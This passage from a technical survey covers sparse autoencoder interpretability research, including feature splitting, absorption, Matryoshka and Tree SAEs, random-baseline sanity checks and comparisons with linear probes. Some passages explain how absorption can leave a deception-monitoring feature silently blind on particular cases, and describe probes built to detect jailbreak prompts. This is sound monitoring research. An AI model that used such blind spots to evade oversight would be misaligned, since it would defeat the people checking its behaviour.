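Features may also be the wrong kind of unit for editing facts. A feature is a property of one activation vector, such as "about baseball", whereas a fact links two things, such as a player and a team. Trying to change the player's team by strengthening the new team's feature would make the model mention that team in many contexts, much as strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature made a model mention the bridge. Changing only the player's team requires changing how the model recalls the team when given the player, which is the step ROME and MEMIT edit.

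## What does a feature dictionary leave out or divide wrongly?

PISCES cannot erase a concept for which the SAE has no feature, and other searches and edits that use features share this limit. A concept may be missing because the SAE never reconstructs it, so it stays in the reconstruction error. It may also be split across several features or merged with something else. This splitting and merging comes largely from the same sparsity pressure that makes features readable.

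### Structure in the reconstruction error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the reconstruction error is random noise by trying to predict the error from the activation vector with a linear formula. If the error were random noise, losing it would matter little to someone looking for concepts.

Directions missing from a dictionary leave an error that can be predicted linearly from the original vector. Suppose a model uses the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the dictionary contains only (1, 0). The SAE then rebuilds (3, 2) as (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 2). For any vector (x, y), the error is (0, y), so a linear formula predicts it exactly.

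Engels and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, fitting the formula on 150,000 of about 247,000 activation vectors and testing it on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A formula for only the error's squared length did better, generally explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Shrinkage cannot explain why the error is so predictable, although Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short. If it could, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation vector, but the cosine similarity between them was only around 0.5.

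Widening the dictionary did little to reduce the part of the error that no linear formula predicts. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, this nonlinear part stayed about the same size however many features the SAE had, as long as L0 was fixed, and only the linear part shrank. In other layers, the nonlinear part fell slightly with width. Wider SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as narrower ones, so switching to a wider dictionary may not help with a text that a narrow one handles poorly.

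One possible cause of the nonlinear error is the SAE's encoder, which is nonlinear and could pick the wrong features. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of the same directions. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These gaps are small, so they only modestly support the view that the nonlinear error contains something other than undiscovered features. Both parts of the error still affected the model, raising its loss roughly in proportion to their size.

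Findings differ on how harmful SAE errors are. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same length. Later experiments showed no such gap when SAE errors were compared with the difference between two real activation vectors, a more natural change for the model than a random direction. SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic changes of the same size.

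Editing a feature can leave information about the concept in the model's activations, because adding the reconstruction error back after the edit also restores any information about the concept that the error contains. A search over features also misses any property represented only in the error.

### How one feature becomes several

A larger dictionary adds new features, but it also splits old ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Bricken and colleagues, who found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

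Splitting follows from the training goal. The token "LIFT", for example, begins with a capital L. A narrow dictionary might have one feature for an initial L in either case. A wider one can have separate features for capital L and lowercase l, so one active feature represents both the letter and its case. Using one feature for the letter and another for the case would require two active features, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

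Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this splitting in a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 features. To measure it, they trained a classifier to recognise a token's first letter from the single best feature, then from the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter L, the second feature raised the score by about 0.08, and each further feature by less than 0.01. For N, no extra feature raised it by as much as 0.01, so one feature was enough. Dictionaries with fewer active features per token had more splits.

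Splitting can be harmless. A user who finds both L features can combine them, and may even prefer to have them separate. But if the user finds only the lowercase feature, searching with it will miss "LIFT", and removing it will leave the capital L feature in place.

Sometimes a general feature splits into specific ones and disappears from the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. If the language model uses the general concept of punctuation, the dictionary no longer has a unit for it. The general direction remains only as a shared component of the specific features' decoder directions.

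### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general feature remains and appears to work. For example, in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 59, one feature is active on most tokens that begin with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter. Another feature, for "short" and its variants, is active instead.

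Chanin and colleagues checked that the "short" feature supplies the missing information. They gave the model examples of words followed by their first letters and asked for the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other feature. When they first removed the part of the feature's direction that a linear probe for "starts with S" uses, the ablation no longer had this effect. The feature's cosine similarity to the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on its own tokens, so it contributes about the same amount in the S direction.

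This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose a text has 100 tokens that begin with S, and 10 of them are "short". The table shows the number of active features in two made-up dictionaries that both rebuild every vector perfectly.

| "Starts with S" feature | Active features on the 10 "short" tokens | Active features on the other 90 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on every S token | 20 | 90 | 110 |
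| Inactive on "short" | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The second dictionary needs fewer active features because the decoder direction of its "short" feature is the sum of the directions for "short" and "starts with S". The reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower, so training pushes toward the dictionary whose "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove the same for the L1 penalty. They consider a general direction **g** and a specific direction **s**, both of length 1 and at right angles, where **s** is never present without **g**. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

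encoder row of the general feature = **g** − δ**s**

decoder direction of the specific feature = **s** + δ**g**

When both properties are present, the general feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific one an activation of 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)**g** + **s** + δ**g**, which is exactly **g** + **s** for every δ. The average penalty is:

penalty = *p*(both) × (2 − δ) + *p*(general only)

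Among the S tokens in the example, the average penalty falls from 1.1 without absorption to 1.0 with full absorption. In the proof, the specific feature's direction can be longer than 1, which by itself lowers an L1 penalty. But absorption still lowers the penalty if all directions must have length 1. The specific feature then needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, on "short", compared with a total of 2 for two separate features, so the average penalty would be about 1.04.

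The gap can be partial. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with four known directions, one of which (the specific property) appeared only together with another (the general property). When the strength of the general property varied, its feature often remained active alongside the specific one, but at about 0.2 instead of 1. When the specific property sometimes appeared alone, the general feature's activation fell only to 0.67. A search with a high activation threshold would miss such cases even though the feature is active. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that directly limits the number of active features instead of using an L1 penalty.

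To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which all the features for a letter were inactive but a linear probe still identified the letter. They counted absorption if one other feature pointed partly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the model's answer:

absorption rate = cases of absorption / tokens the probe identifies correctly

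*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in wider and sparser dictionaries. Its measure probably underestimates the rate, because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has already copied the word's first letter to the position where it writes the answer.

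First letters are an unusually clean test because every token has a right answer. Deception has no such list of right answers to check a feature against, which makes absorption a serious problem for monitoring. A feature could be active on every example an observer looks at and still be inactive on particular cases. Neither a list of its strongest activations nor a label written from them would reveal the gap, because both use only text on which the feature is active.

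Features in the sparsest dictionaries, those with the lowest L0, were usually right when active but missed many tokens. Features in dictionaries with a high L0 missed fewer tokens but activated wrongly more often. No Gemma Scope feature identified first letters as well as the linear probe did.

These problems also affect edits. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model give a wrong first letter by setting the feature for the true letter to zero and raising the feature for another letter to its usual strength. With the best dictionaries, this worked quite well on average, but it had full effect on some tokens and none on others. Dictionaries with 16,000 features worked better than those with 65,000. Jiang and colleagues found that larger dictionaries did better for searching text, so the right size seems to depend on the task.

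### Is there a basic unit?

Splitting and absorption would matter less if some dictionary size gave the correct set of units. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones). Comparing dictionaries of different sizes can test completeness and atomicity, but whether two training runs give the same set is a separate question.

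SAE stitching tests a dictionary's completeness by moving features into it from a larger dictionary. Suppose the small SAE reconstructs the activation (2, 3) as (2, 0). A feature that contributes (0, 3) removes the error, so it must carry information that the small dictionary lacked. A near-copy of an existing feature would contribute another (2, 0), giving (4, 0) and a larger error, so it can only replace the existing feature.

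Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. In GPT-2, they counted a feature in the larger dictionary as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. They used eight GPT-2 dictionaries, from 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. Both adding the new features and swapping in the others improved reconstruction on average.

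The dictionary with 768 features lacks some that the dictionary with 1,536 contains, and these missing features account for part of its error. For example, the larger dictionary has a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in the smaller one have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where the "make sure" feature is active, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. In total, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) have no close match in the smaller one. This count depends on the similarity cutoff, however, and Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 instead of 0.7 for Gemma Scope after exploring the data.

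Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. The sparsity penalty also encourages such combinations, because they reduce the number of active features. For example, a dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six separate features, two of which are active for a blue square. If it has nine features, it can use one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active for a blue square.

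Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 "meta-features". The table shows how it divided three features.

| Feature | Some of its meta-features |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, words starting with a capital E |
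| Rugby | Sports, words starting with R, Ireland, sports leagues |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Given descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the meta-features are meaningful, but not that they are the model's real units, because an SAE returns a sum of directions for any vector it receives. This SAE also left 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained.

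A comparison with smaller dictionaries is more convincing. Many meta-features closely matched features that an ordinary SAE of similar size had learned directly from GPT-2's activations. Replacing the meta-features' directions with these matches, and retraining only the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly worse. Features in a wide dictionary can therefore be described as combinations of features in a narrow one. Absorption would also produce the meta-feature for a capital E within "Einstein", since the "Einstein" feature would have to represent the letter if the general feature for it were inactive.

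The model may still use "Einstein" as a unit, since a concept can have parts and still play a role of its own. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. They advise trying several dictionary widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Their result also suggests that editing a feature can have side effects. If the "Einstein" direction is partly a direction for German things, ablating it will also weaken the German part of the vector.

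### Matryoshka training

If sparsity causes these faults, a different training goal might reduce them. Matryoshka SAEs, which Gemma Scope 2 uses, take their name from Russian nesting dolls. The features have a fixed order, and the SAE has to rebuild each activation vector several times, first with only a small group of features from the start of the list and then with larger and larger groups. The loss adds up the errors:

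loss = Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**ₘ‖²

Here **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and the sum runs over the chosen group sizes. The loss also includes a small term to prevent dead features. The early features have to be useful without the later ones, so they tend to be general.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. The first group includes the S feature but not the "short" feature.

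| On the token "short" | S feature active | S feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error, all features | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, first group alone | 1 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE's loss does not include the last row, so leaving the S feature inactive always lowers it. In the Matryoshka loss, leaving the S feature inactive adds 1 to the error of the first group. With a penalty of λ for each active feature, the loss would be 1 + 2λ with the S feature active and 2 + λ with it inactive, so absorption would lower the loss only if λ were greater than 1.

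Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data in which some properties appear only together with a more general one. The ordinary SAE's general features were inactive whenever a more specific one was active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered almost exactly the right directions. In a small model trained on children's stories, they then compared a feature for female words across ordinary SAEs of increasing size. In a dictionary of 300 features, it was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily", but in a dictionary of 1,000 it was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

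On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than ordinary SAEs. Their decoder directions also overlapped less, a sign that they merged fewer concepts. But they left slightly more variance unexplained and took somewhat longer to train. A user who picks a dictionary only by how well it rebuilds activations could therefore choose the one with more absorption.

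Bussmann and colleagues think the result suggests that simple changes in training may overcome faults once thought fundamental to SAEs. SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs, gave similar results, but it is not an independent check because its first author, Adam Karvonen, also worked on the Matryoshka paper. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced splitting, absorption and merged concepts in SAEBench's tests on Gemma 2 2B. They were also among the best at removing a chosen concept, and they performed as well or better as dictionaries grew, whereas ordinary SAEs often get worse. The same paper notes that the faults do not disappear entirely. Researchers must also choose the group sizes, and these affect which concepts the dictionary treats as general.

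### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

A Matryoshka SAE orders its features but does not record which specific feature belongs to which general one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards from how often the features are active together:

coverage = tokens where both features are active / tokens where the specific feature is active

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that identifying a feature's more specific "children" by coverage can mislead. One feature in the paper is active mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". A feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" counts as its child because the time feature is weakly active on those words. Another feature is active on about 20% of all tokens and has no clear meaning, yet many unrelated features count as its children.

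They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child is active, and use its direction **p** as an estimate of the child's concept:

reconstruction score = the smaller of **p** · **d**(child) and **p** · **d**(parent)

The score is high only if both decoder directions help rebuild the concept, and it is low for the political feature and its supposed parent.

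The Tree SAE, published in May 2026, gives most features a parent during training and lets a child be active only when its parent is. It reconstructs the activation vector level by level, much as a Matryoshka SAE does. If a child stops activating, training moves it to a parent that is active on tokens the SAE still reconstructs poorly.

On GPT-2, with 24,000 features, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similarly little splitting and absorption, and both had less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs merged slightly more concepts than Matryoshka SAEs but reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. This suggests that an SAE can avoid absorption without losing as much reconstruction quality as Matryoshka SAEs do. Matching Pursuit SAEs, another hierarchical design, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, had the best reconstruction in the comparison but more splitting and absorption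 than TopK SAEs.

Tree SAEs also had many more parent-child pairs that met both conditions. This is less independent evidence, because Cao and colleagues designed the training to satisfy the conditions they then measured. The main comparison covers one layer of a small model from 2019, and the advantage over Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption was clearest in small dictionaries and mostly gone at 49,000 features. Cao and colleagues also report more dead features than in other SAEs, and some pairs with unrelated meanings. Under the strict activation rule, a parent that is wrongly inactive on a token also switches off all its descendants there.

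## Do learned features do better than random directions and simpler methods?

Matryoshka and Tree SAEs score better than older designs on several tests, but these scores are hard to interpret without knowing how a dictionary that lacks the model's real features would score. A feature can look meaningful for reasons unrelated to what the model represents.

One such reason is that text itself is highly structured. Any procedure that gives every occurrence of "festival" a similar vector will let an SAE learn a feature for "festival", whether or not the model uses the word. Another reason is that the test may be too easy. A label that is only roughly right can still separate a feature's passages from random text, and the best of 70,000 features for a concept will usually be somewhat useful.

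As controls, researchers replace part of the SAE with random numbers, or train the SAE on a language model with random weights, and see how far the scores fall. They also give the same task to a simpler method that does not use an SAE.

### Recovering known features from artificial data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, where the right answer is known. They drew 3,200 random directions of length 1 in a space with 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as a sparse sum of them:

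**x** = b₁c₁**f**₁ + b₂c₂**f**₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀**f**₃₂₀₀

Here **f**ᵢ is the direction of true feature *i*, cᵢ is a random strength that is usually close to 1, and bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Each vector contains 20 features on average. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so the SAEs had exactly the right size and sparsity, which nobody can guarantee for a real model. A true feature's recovery score is its cosine similarity to the closest decoder direction.

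In one version of the data, all features are equally common. In the other, their frequencies range from about 1 in 16 vectors to 1 in 300,000, which is more like real text. The table shows the share of true features each design recovered. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token.

| SAE design | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
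|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction did not mean that an SAE had found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features per token allows fewer alternative solutions. Both Gemma Scope suites use designs like those that failed here.

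Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common. In this set-up, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance with these alone. The most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK's result is therefore better for ordinary vectors than it sounds, but TopK still misses most of the rare features.

The artificial problem may also be harder than the real one in one respect, because absent features are harder to distinguish from present ones. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the direction of an absent feature typically has a dot product of about √(20/100), or 0.45, with the vector, compared with about 1 for a feature that is present. For Gemma 2 2B, the figure for an absent feature would be only about 0.26 if the model's features were also random directions, with 160 present in 2,304 dimensions.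 However, the artificial features occur independently, whereas real ones are often correlated. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. With K at 20, the average recovery score was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs, although all four explained at least 77% of the variance.

### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They trained each SAE with 73,728 features on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and repeated the comparison at a later layer and on Llama-3-8B.

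| Baseline | What stays random | What the SAE still learns |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | All decoder directions | The encoder, which determines when each feature is active |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each decoder direction, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point | The encoder and the rest of each direction |
| Frozen encoder | All encoder rows | The activation thresholds and the decoder directions |

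Besides reconstruction, they measured three things that people often take as evidence of meaningful features. They measured interpretability with detection scores for the labels of 200 features from each SAE. For sparse probing, they chose the feature whose activity differed most between texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a news topic, then used only that feature to classify new texts. Guessing would score 0.5 on both tests.

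The causal editing test used RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about things such as cities. For example, an edit might copy some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model says Paris is in Japan but still says people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

In the paper's summary, the baselines score slightly below fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly above them on editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing and editing scores come from different baselines, so they don't show that any single baseline nearly matches SAEs on both. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

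| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the fully trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but not on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

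An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would never change the target fact but would always preserve the others. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. At the later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines nearly match them there, but mainly because no SAE in the comparison could edit facts well.

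Labels and probing depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. The soft-frozen decoder's interpretability score of 0.88 therefore does not show that random activation patterns are easy to label. The frozen encoder is a more direct test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The frozen decoder in the table is also not completely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. With directions drawn uniformly instead, the variance explained fell from 0.570 to 0.430 and probing from 0.692 to 0.669.

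The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. At the limit of what the rule allows, a decoder direction is:

**d** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

The vector **r** is the random starting direction, and training can set **u** to any direction at right angles to **r**. If **u** points along a true feature, **d** has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that feature. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

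Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen direction reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the baseline must work by combining nearly random directions. But a direction can carry information about a feature without matching it closely, as Chanin and colleagues' "short" feature did for the letter S.

They also tried stricter limits on how far the directions could move. The table also includes the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder, whose directions are sampled uniformly and cannot move.

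| Lowest similarity to the random start | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

A limit of 0.95 lets a direction turn by only 18 degrees, yet it raises the variance explained from 0.430 to 0.691 and the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681. Small learned changes to each direction therefore seem to account for much of the performance. Probing with one feature, however, works slightly better with fully frozen directions than with soft-frozen ones, so it is a poor test of whether an SAE has learned the right directions.

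In significance tests with three training runs per SAE, the fully trained SAEs explained more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure. There seems to be no published reply to the baselines yet.

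These results are a good reason to distrust a high label or probing score reported without a control. They do not show that random directions work as well as learned ones, because the baselines that did best had also learned a great deal.

### SAEs on random transformers

Another control leaves the SAE alone and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

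- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the original embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token;
- a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that even two occurrences of the same word have nothing in common.

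They labelled 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels with fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored worse relative to the trained ones. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

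A randomised transformer has learned nothing about language, but its input still has structure. If a vector is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any fixed matrix W gives another sparse sum:

W(z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂) = z₁(W**d**₁) + z₂(W**d**₂)

The strengths z₁ and z₂ stay the same and only the directions change, so an SAE could still find them. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that passing data through a random MLP made it look sparser. They do not determine which effect explains their main result.

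Features from the randomised and trained models differed even where the scores were similar. Those from randomised models tended to respond to a single token. One was active on "Fest", in names such as "Comic Fest", and another on "trainers", whether the word meant shoes or people. In the trained model, a middle-layer feature was active in several phrases about economic development.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens:

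entropy = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token *t*'s share of the feature's total activation in the passages used to label it. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread over many tokens has a high entropy. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed lower in the randomised models, where high-entropy features also tended to have poor labels. The trained model, by contrast, had some features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

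The paper's original title was *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Heap and colleagues later narrowed the title to a claim about the metrics, and they say that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones. According to a forum discussion of the first version, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, other interpretability researchers held a similar view, accepting the result but attributing part of it to the labelling pipeline.

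An average label score therefore cannot show that a dictionary describes anything the model learned. Entropy helps, but an SAE could also get a high entropy by learning features with no clear meaning, as the control did. Tests of a feature's effect on the output are harder for a random transformer's features to pass, since strengthening one could not make the model write sensibly about anything.

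### Features against ordinary classifiers

Even if a dictionary has learned real features, a simpler method may do the same job better. AxBench showed that this is true of steering. A linear probe is the obvious alternative for detecting concepts. It applies logistic regression directly to the model's activation vectors and needs only labelled examples.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player or whether a headline had been on the front page. The main tests used the last token's activation vector at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope.

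To build an SAE probe, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They expected these probes to help most when examples were scarce or unreliable. If a few features already match the concept, a classifier that uses only those should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Comparing many SAE probes with one ordinary probe would have favoured the SAEs, because the best of many results is partly luck.

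With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They then made the task harder in four ways:

| Condition | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No average gain |
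| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Changed text | 8 datasets with translated, misspelt or otherwise altered test examples | SAE probes often did worse |

In the last two conditions, validation data would not resemble the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One feature shows why the probes did worse on altered text. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones. The feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. Its label mentioned living rooms but did not indicate this difference between languages. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing features whose labels seemed irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than the probes had lost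 on the altered text.

Earlier research at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. That comparison used each feature's maximum over all tokens, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same on 60 datasets. SAE probes now beat the ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. But the ordinary probes were still limited to one token. A fairer alternative learns which tokens to look at:

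score = Σₜ aₜ(**x**ₜ · **v**)

aₜ = exp(**x**ₜ · **q**) / Σₛ exp(**x**ₛ · **q**)

Here **x**ₜ is the activation vector of token *t*. Training sets **q**, which determines how much weight each token gets, and **v**, which determines how the vector affects the answer. When both the SAE probes and the probes they were compared with could use either one token or all of them, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Most of their apparent advantage had come from seeing more of the text.

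Probes with 16 features improved slightly with newer SAE designs, but the trend across eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024 was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as "substantially more negative" than those the same team had posted a few months earlier.

These results are strong evidence against using SAEs as classifiers, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real. An SAE probe uses a compressed version of the activation vector, while an ordinary probe uses all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a small advantage. A probing score, even one below logistic regression's, therefore does not show whether a feature is meaningful.

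### Google DeepMind's change of priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had made Gemma Scope, ran a similar test for a practical purpose. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They tested the detectors on kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data.

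A monitor has to cope with tricks its developers have not seen, so this is a more realistic test than one on familiar examples. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the team hoped that a classifier using a few interpretable features would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. But linear probes on the full activation vectors did better than the SAE probes, working almost perfectly and taking little compute to run. The team also became less confident in the argument that interpretable features should generalise better.

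Because of this and parallel research, Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority "for the moment". SAEs could still be useful even if studying them was not the best use of the team's time. The team released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* links to the earlier reasoning but says the team still hopes the suite will be useful to other researchers, particularly for studying the more complex behaviour of newer models.

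One of the uses it suggests is analysing directions already found with supervised methods. For instance, a developer could train a linear probe to detect harmful requests, then check which dictionary features lie close to the probe's direction. Those features might help explain what the probe detects.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues first published a broader argument for this kind of use in June 2025, after the probing results but before the frozen baselines. They divide tasks by whether the researcher can name the concept at the start. Someone who wants to detect basketball players, steer towards the Golden Gate Bridge or erase knowledge of biological weapons can do so, while someone who wants to know what makes readers click on a headline has to find the concept first.

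Peng and colleagues argue that the main negative results all concern known concepts, for which good alternatives exist. A linear probe can learn from examples of the concept, and a chat model can follow an instruction to mention it. Unlike these methods, an SAE can list concepts that might matter without being told what to look for. Peng and colleagues cite work by Movva and colleagues, who used features to find concepts that predict how much attention headlines get or which party a speech in Congress comes from. They also cite research at Anthropic on which concepts a language model represents while adding numbers or writing a poem.

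A concept can be familiar and still count as "unknown" here. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing beforehand that it predicts clicks on headlines. Peng and colleagues do not claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they mention Arad and colleagues' improved steering results as a reason to keep trying.

The distinction explains the pattern of results well, but the controls still matter, and how much depends on what the researcher wants to learn about. A researcher studying a dataset only needs a feature to suggest a hypothesis, which can be checked against the texts. Jiang and colleagues did this when a feature led them to the phrase "I hope it is correct" in a model's training data. Their finding would hold even if the feature came from a partly random SAE, because the phrase was in the data.

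A list of labelled features cannot by itself show which concepts a model uses, because an SAE trained on a transformer with random weights also produces features with good labels. To find out which concepts the model uses, researchers also need to change the features and check that the model's behaviour changes as the labels predict.

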